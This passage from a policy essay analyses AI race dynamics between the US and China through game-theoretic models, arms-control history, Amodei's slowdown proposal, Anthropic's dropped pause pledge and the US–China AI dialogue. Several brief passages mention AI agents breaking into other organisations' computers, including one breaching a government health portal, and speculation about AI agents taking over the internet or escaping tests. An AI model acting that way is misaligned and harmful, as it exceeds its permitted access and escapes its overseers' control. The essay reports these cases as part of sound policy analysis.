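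The table probably makes testing look worse than it is. Testing a finished model delays its release, but the developer's other teams can work on the next one in the meantime. If they do, every model reaches customers six weeks late, but the lead in development stays at four months. A rule that forbids work on the next model until the last one has passed is more dangerous, because a company that trains three models a year would lose four and a half months in the first year, which is more than the lead. A critic of a testing rule should therefore check whether it delays training or only release.

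OpenAI's partial pause in August cost it at most two weeks, about an eighth of a four-month lead.

### Why a close race makes both sides careless

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of developers who compete to build the first very powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much caution to take, from 0 to 1. Caution slows it down.
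2. The team with the highest skill minus caution finishes first.
3. The winner's system is safe with a probability equal to its caution. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
4. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The number *e* is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing.

Take two teams that know each other's skill, and call the leader's advantage *Δ*. If the leader chooses caution *s* and wins, the follower scores *s* × (1 − *e*) on average. The follower could instead win by choosing slightly less caution than *s* − *Δ*, which would give it an average score of almost *s* − *Δ*. This is worth doing only if *s* is greater than *Δ* / *e*. So the leader can afford caution of

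*Δ* / *e*

and no more. If complete caution would take a year, a four-month lead makes *Δ* a third. When each side thinks the other's victory is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), the leader can afford only four months of caution, and the chance of disaster is 67%. When *e* is a half, it can afford eight months, and the chance of disaster is 33%. When *e* is a third or less, it can afford the whole year.

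A long lead therefore helps, as the critics of restraint say. But the more the follower is tempted to overtake, the less careful the leader can be. How careful America can be depends partly on how much China would mind an American victory, so anything that makes Chinese leaders more afraid of one reduces the benefit of the lead.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger increases with the number of teams and with how much the teams know about one another's abilities. A team that knows it is just behind can work out exactly how much caution to drop. This counts against the hope that openness alone will calm a race. But teams in the model cannot make agreements with one another or see how careful the others are being, which is the kind of information inspectors would collect.

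The model is also simplified in that it has one race with one winner, and caution always slows development. In reality, some safety work makes products more useful, and the second country to build a technology often gets much the same benefits as the first.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Whether two states can agree to slow down depends on which outcome each prefers most. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does best by racing while the other holds back, and racing is the better choice whatever the other does. Both end up racing, although both would prefer mutual restraint. In an assurance game, each likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to race. The numbers below are one state's scores, and higher is better.

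| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game: hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game: race | 3 | 1 |

In the assurance game, a state does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Inspections can turn the first game into the second. Suppose each state has a probability *d* of catching the other's cheating before the cheat gains anything. If it does, both race and score 1. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth 4 − 3*d* on average, which is less than the 3 points for mutual restraint if *d* is more than a third. At a detection rate of 50%, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. At 80%, any chance above one in eight is enough, because holding back against a rival that races then loses few points.

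Leaders' incentives can also change without inspections if they come to think that winning the race might kill them too. President Donald Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" describes a prisoner's dilemma. If he thought the winner might lose control of its own system, racing alone would be worth less to him.

Sceptics of an AI agreement cite the record of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three built weapons. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors did not discover until after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers have kept their weapons, although it obliges them to negotiate on disarmament.

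Nuclear weapons have also spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also an imperfect comparison, because it mostly requires weaker states to forgo weapons that stronger ones keep. An American–Chinese agreement on AI would restrain the two leaders, as arms control between America and the Soviet Union did.

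Two arms control agreements show how much inspection matters. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history after signing it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's sites, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violating it.

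Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on missiles but easier than limits on biological weapons. Inspectors could find a large data centre by its buildings and electricity use, and they could count chips. They would have much more trouble detecting better algorithms, copied model weights, or a company that secretly used a model it had promised only to study. An agreement to limit the largest training runs would therefore be much easier to check than one to stop AI progress in general.

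### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing down without giving up the lead. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) lists his three steps as outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports Amodei's main reason for urgency, a prediction that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down.

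Amodei accepted much of the rival-state argument. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", but also that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China. To protect the American lead in the meantime, he asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres in other countries, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

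Trump rejected any slowdown, calling the efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America. Beijing objected to the other half of the plan. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. According to CoinGape, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University connected Amodei's position to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese models. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would both help Anthropic against its competitors, which is a fair reason to check his claims but doesn't show that they are wrong.

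The race model makes the disagreement about chips clearer. If chip controls lengthen the American lead from four months to six but also raise the enmity of Chinese leaders from 0.5 to 0.75, America can exercise eight months of caution with or without them. The controls would add time for safety, as Amodei hopes, if they lengthened the lead without making China much more hostile, but not if they mostly persuaded Beijing that America wants to keep it down.

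Evidence on how much controls lengthen the lead is mixed. Trump has said that China will make its own chips if America doesn't sell them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), and Bessent says that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, while it builds up its own supply. But if Bessent is right that Chinese chips are many years behind, refusing to sell American ones should still slow China down for some time.

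Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of AI, disputes the second premise more directly. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) he argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build AI that outperforms people at most tasks, and that talk of a race may start one. Chinese policy has put more emphasis on applying AI throughout the economy, as in the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. His warning fits the race model, in which fear of the other side makes both less careful. But a government's plans can change faster than a rival can react, and several Chinese companies say they want to build AI that outperforms people at most tasks. A small lag also means that those companies are close behind, whatever their government intends.

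### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic had already acted on the rival argument. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

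In the terms of the game, Anthropic replaced an unconditional promise to hold back with a conditional one. That makes sense for a single company in a prisoner's dilemma, but if every developer adopts the same policy, nobody pauses when the race is close, which is when disaster is most likely in the model. Dropping the unconditional promise also removed a reason for other companies to expect restraint.

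The excuse that rivals would take the lead is weaker when a government makes it than when a company does. Anthropic's closest competitors include OpenAI and Google, and an American law could stop all three at once. Only foreign developers could then use the time to get ahead, and they are further behind. The race between American companies is not evidence against an American rule, because the rule would solve that problem.

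Promises between companies can also work like an assurance game. When Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators, Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. This promise was less risky than a promise to pause, since neither company would lose much if the other broke it.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have been talking, with few results so far. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and Bessent led a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York in September, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster 央视新闻. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel to warn each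 other about AI incidents. As InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports, the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would trigger a warning or what each side would have to share.

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, proposed three subjects for the November US-China AI dialogue: a common way of grading risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a role for other countries. It called for reporting deadlines and consequences for a side that failed to report. This is close to what an assurance game needs, but the proposal covers accidents, not the pace of development.

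Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Only a few American states have such rules, so a federal reporting law would help both at home and internationally. American critics who cite China as a reason to oppose reporting rules are mistaken, because without those rules Washington may have no incident information to share with Beijing and little standing to request any.

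The evidence from November was mixed. Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 16 November his government announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres. The limits took effect three days later, on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

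Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the two presidents had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this, and neither government has explained how anyone would check it. Trump also told the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The next day he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, without giving details. The announcement was a real change from September, when he had presented rules mainly as a gift to China, but so far only in what he says.

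It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The two sides had set it for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. Three days before then, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote about it as a future event in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). He proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

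His proposal fits the four-month example well. If both countries required six weeks of testing, neither would gain on the other. A company that cheated would gain at most six weeks per model, so the agreement could survive weak inspection much better than a training ban could.

### Whether China would be less careful

China already regulates some AI more strictly than America does. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public chatbots or similar services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice, this means they need approval before launch. That is close to licensing, which in America is only a bill. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content.

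But these rules mostly target different dangers. The official testing standard concentrates on political content, discrimination, privacy and inaccurate answers. It does not require developers to show that a model is unable to help someone make a biological weapon or to escape from a test. The 2023 measures also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not have covered an accident like the Hugging Face breach. China's official AI safety framework discusses loss of control over AI, but it is voluntary.

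Evidence about companies more clearly supports the fourth premise. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, graded seven developers on safety in July 2025. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, and the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, each got an F. The grades depended heavily on what companies published about themselves, so they may partly measure how much companies disclose. Chinese developers also often let anyone download their models, so they can't recall a dangerous one, though Meta has done the same.

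Chinese officials may see America as the less careful state. In 2026 the best-known cases of AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers involved two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Chen Yixin, who runs China's security ministry, warned in September that hostile forces could use AI to threaten the country's political security and critical infrastructure.

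Some of the difference in caution may come from China being behind. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the follower takes less caution than the leader because it is trying to catch up. With a four-month lead and an enmity of a half, the leader's caution is two-thirds and the follower's is one-third. If China took the lead, it would have room to be more careful than it is now, and America might become less careful. Someone who predicts how China would behave in the lead from how it behaves now is likely to overestimate the danger, though perhaps not by much if its companies are careless for other reasons.

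### How bad a rival's lead would be

The fifth premise is partly a judgement about values. A Chinese lead could give an authoritarian government better tools for surveillance, cyberattacks and war, and more influence abroad. The size of this danger depends on how long the lead lasts. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this did not give it lasting control over the Soviet Union. If AI spreads slowly through the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a lead of a few months may matter little. But if AI soon does most AI research, the leader might turn a small advantage into a much larger one.

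These judgements can go into a simple test. Let *R* be the number of percentage points by which a rule reduces the chance of catastrophe, *q* the number of points by which it raises the chance that the rival takes the lead, and *w* how bad the rival's lead would be as a share of how bad a catastrophe would be. The rule is worthwhile, as far as this objection goes, if

*R* > *q* × *w*

*w* should include the added risk that the rival would itself cause a catastrophe. For example, if a Chinese lead raised the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and its other harms were a fifth as bad as a catastrophe, *w* would be about 30%.

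The table below gives the smallest *R* that would justify each measure. It assumes that the six-week test raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 1 percentage point, the conditional pause by 10 and the unilateral pause by 60. These increases are rough guesses based on a four-month lead.

| Measure | Rival's lead is 5% as bad as catastrophe | 30% as bad | As bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week test | 0.05 points | 0.3 points | 1 point |
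| One-year pause by America alone | 3 points | 18 points | 60 points |
| Pause conditional on China's | 0.5 points | 3 points | 10 points |

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and *w* at 30% could accept the unilateral pause only if it removed nearly all of the danger, which a single year is unlikely to do. The same person could accept the conditional pause if it removed about 14% of the danger, and the test if it removed about 1.5%. The unilateral pause is defensible only for people who think a Chinese lead would be much less bad than a catastrophe, or who expect China to slow down once it has no one to follow.

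The table leaves out the other costs of waiting, such as delayed medicines. It also treats *q* as fixed, although governments can reduce it. Better security for model weights would make it harder for a rival to catch up by theft, and inspections would shorten the time in which it could cheat. A critic who accepts the first four premises therefore still has to explain why a government should drop the rule instead of keeping it and taking these steps.
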